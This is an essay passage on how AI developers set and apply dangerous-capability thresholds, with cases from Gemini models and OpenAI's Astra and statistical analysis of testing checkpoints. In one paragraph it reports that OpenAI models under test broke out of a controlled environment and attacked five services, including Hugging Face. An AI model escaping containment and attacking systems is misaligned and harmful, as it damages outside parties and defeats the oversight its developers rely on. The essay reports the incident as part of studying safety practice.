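The total rose from 21 to 22 out of 48 between March and May, an increase of about 2 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so the repeat test could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points. It was more useful for checking that the model had not made a very large gain.

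Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, lists a score of 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges, up from 4 for Deep Think. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gain that large only about once in 200 comparisons. The company had also prepared 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was above the alert threshold and below the critical level. Without the harder set, evaluators would have had little room to measure further progress. Even so, 13 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 21%.

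The alert has since affected how the company tests each new model. In February 2026, it found Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessor and ran additional tests before deciding that the model was still below the critical level (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). In July, it cleared a smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, mainly by comparing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also reported separate cyber tests because of the earlier alerts (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026). In September, it released Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026).

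By July 2026 the cyber alert had been active for more than a year without a model reaching the critical level. An alert level is meant to start closer investigation while there is still time, so this doesn't make it a false alarm. But once every new model sets off the alert, it gives no further warning, and the developer needs another alert level, closer to the critical level, to show when the danger has increased again.

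Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards before it knew whether the model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but that the company needed more study to assess the critical level. The safeguards included interventions to block dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and limits on abusive accounts.

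In November Google DeepMind announced that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. In hindsight, the added safeguards were a response to a false alarm. The company still kept similar safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro.

Meanwhile, the company had changed its definition of the critical level. In August, a model reached that level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, the model would have to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions.

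The new definition may well be better, since harm matters more than the score on a biology test. But changing the definition and the model at the same time makes it hard for outsiders to tell why an alert stopped. In the running example, a developer that raised its threshold from 50% to 55% after checkpoint 7 would have no alarm at checkpoints 8 and 9, even though the scores were still rising. The developer could avoid this confusion by publishing ratings for both the old and new models under each definition.

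### OpenAI's Astra

In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, had become much better at programming and cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

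OpenAI acted on this doubt the same day it disclosed it. It tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

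The pauses that summer had another cause besides Astra's test results. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's results when it described its response on August 18. The next table separates the measures as far as the company's statements allow.

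| Measure | Timing in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs in which models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the attack | Hugging Face incident |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | Described on August 18 | Stronger training security after the incident; Astra's results added urgency |
| Pause Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Announced August 7 | Possible Critical capability |
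| Monitor all use of Astra with tools | Announced August 7 | Possible Critical capability |
| Hold the largest reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Safeguards and evidence of good behaviour not yet sufficient |
| Limit access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Announced September 1 | Confirmed Critical capability |

The dates suggest that the finding about Astra did not prompt the two-week pause. If the pause was over when OpenAI described it on August 18, it had begun by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Outsiders can say only that the incident and the model's growing ability both contributed.

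On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but its training data might have included some of the answers, so evaluators built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model. Experts also tested Astra against well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks.

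OpenAI restarted the large run four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company had been waiting for stronger safeguards, not a lower score, so the confirmed crossing didn't keep the run on hold. Tying the restart to safeguards makes a pause less sensitive to noise. A developer that paused at checkpoint 3 until its safeguards were ready would have no reason to resume because of the 46% at checkpoint 4.

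OpenAI gave no total cost, but wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If its computing power for running models were fixed, the 20% monitoring overhead would reduce the monitored work it could run by about 17%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Forlini reports that outside experts estimated the cost of the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, but this estimate does not cover the pause.

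OpenAI expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. It also planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some organisations from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

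These burdens are a poor guide to the harm a false alarm about capability would do. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, OpenAI would have unnecessarily restricted work on it for about three and a half weeks. But the company would have needed much of the new security anyway because of the Hugging Face attack, and later models would probably have needed the rest.

A company might gain from announcing that its own model is dangerously capable. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that people disagree about whether to take the industry's warnings at face value. Some investors in Anthropic wanted its chief executive to talk less about disaster, while another considered the company's warnings credible. OpenAI accepted a delay to Astra, which a company seeking only publicity would want to avoid. It was also reporting two of the flaws Astra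 had found to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws were real. The maintainers could not confirm that Astra met the threshold, however, because OpenAI wrote the definition and applied it.

### The highest of several scores

A developer that tests several snapshots of a model also has to decide which result counts. Anthropic often used the highest score for Claude Opus 4.6, but for Claude Mythos 5.1 it used the release candidate's score and the trend across earlier snapshots. xAI instead ran every evaluation for Grok 4 Fast on one checkpoint close to the final version (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025).

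Luck inflates the highest score across checkpoints, and the inflation grows with the number of checkpoints. The table assumes 200 independent attempts per checkpoint and no real difference between checkpoints.

| Snapshots tested | Average highest score, true rate 47% | Highest score reaches 50%, true rate 47% | Highest score stays below 50%, true rate 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 22% | 18% |
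| 2 | 49.0% | 39% | 3% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 71% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 91% | Under 0.1% |

With five snapshots, the highest score is about 4.1 points too high on average. Using the same 40 tasks for every snapshot, with five attempts at each task, reduces the error to about 3.4 points. An easy set of tasks would still raise every score.

Developers may accept the bias from using the highest score because averaging can hide a dangerous snapshot. Suppose four snapshots have a true success rate of 45% and a fifth has a rate of 55%. The mean true rate is 47%, and the average of the five measured scores would reach 50% only about 3% of the time. A rule that escalates when the highest score is at least 53% would trigger about 75% of the time.

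The 53% cutoff also prevents most of the extra false alarms. If all five snapshots had a true rate of 47%, their highest score would reach 53% about 23% of the time, close to the chance that a single snapshot would reach 50%. If all five had a true rate of 53%, the rule would miss the crossing about 2% of the time, compared with 18% for a single test. The improvement comes from running five times as many attempts, 1,000 instead of 200.

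Evaluators can also use the highest score only to choose which snapshot to retest. If all five snapshots have a true rate of 47%, the highest score averages 51.1% on the first test, but the retest averages 47%. As with any retest, the developer has to plan this one in advance.

The bias also makes clearance harder. With 200 attempts, a snapshot with a true success rate of 40% passes the 95% clearance test 86% of the time. If the developer requires the highest of five such snapshots to pass, all five must pass, and the chance falls to 47%. That requirement is reasonable if the developer stores every snapshot where a thief might reach it, but harder to justify if the developer has deleted the others and only the released model could cause harm.

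Testing fewer snapshots avoids the inflation, but developers must then be confident that the untested ones are similar to those they tested. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons-related tests on an earlier version. It then ran general capability tests and limited additional testing on the final version, and found no material change in capability.

Such a check is more reassuring if it can detect small changes. With 200 attempts on each version, a developer testing for a statistically significant rise at the 5% level would detect a real increase of 5 points only about a quarter of the time. Missing that increase matters little if the model is far below the threshold, but a model at 47% could cross the threshold without the developer noticing.

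### How often precautions turn out to be right

Developers made three of these decisions because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they later published at least some evidence about whether it had.

| Model | Response to the doubt | What developers found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards at release | No clear answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Extra safeguards at release | Below the critical level |
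| Astra | Stricter controls and paused work during development | At the Critical level |

One confirmed crossing in two resolved cases is far too little evidence to estimate how often such precautions are necessary. Even if the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because companies choose what to publish, and a case that leads to a delay attracts more attention than one that is quietly cleared.

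Whether a precaution proves necessary is also a poor test of the decision to take it. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds about 4.8%. It should then expect about 19 out of 20 alarms raised near that threshold to be false. Google DeepMind could therefore have been right to add safeguards to Deep Think even if they prove unnecessary. Likewise, Astra's confirmed crossing doesn't show that OpenAI would act early enough next time.

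Missed crossings are much harder to count than false alarms. If Anthropic had been wrong to clear Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, the mistake might have gone unnoticed. A criminal who used a model successfully would have reason to keep quiet, and in most cases no criminal would try. Developers also have little commercial reason to retest a model after a better one has replaced it.

Developers could learn more from their own decisions by recording, each time they clear a model or escalate, how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. They could then retest a random selection of older models when better tasks and scaffolds become available. If 40% of the retested models given a 10% probability had crossed the threshold, the developer would know that its estimates were too low. Detecting smaller errors would take many retests. Even if ten cleared models all passed a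 perfectly accurate retest, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of wrong clearances would be 26%.
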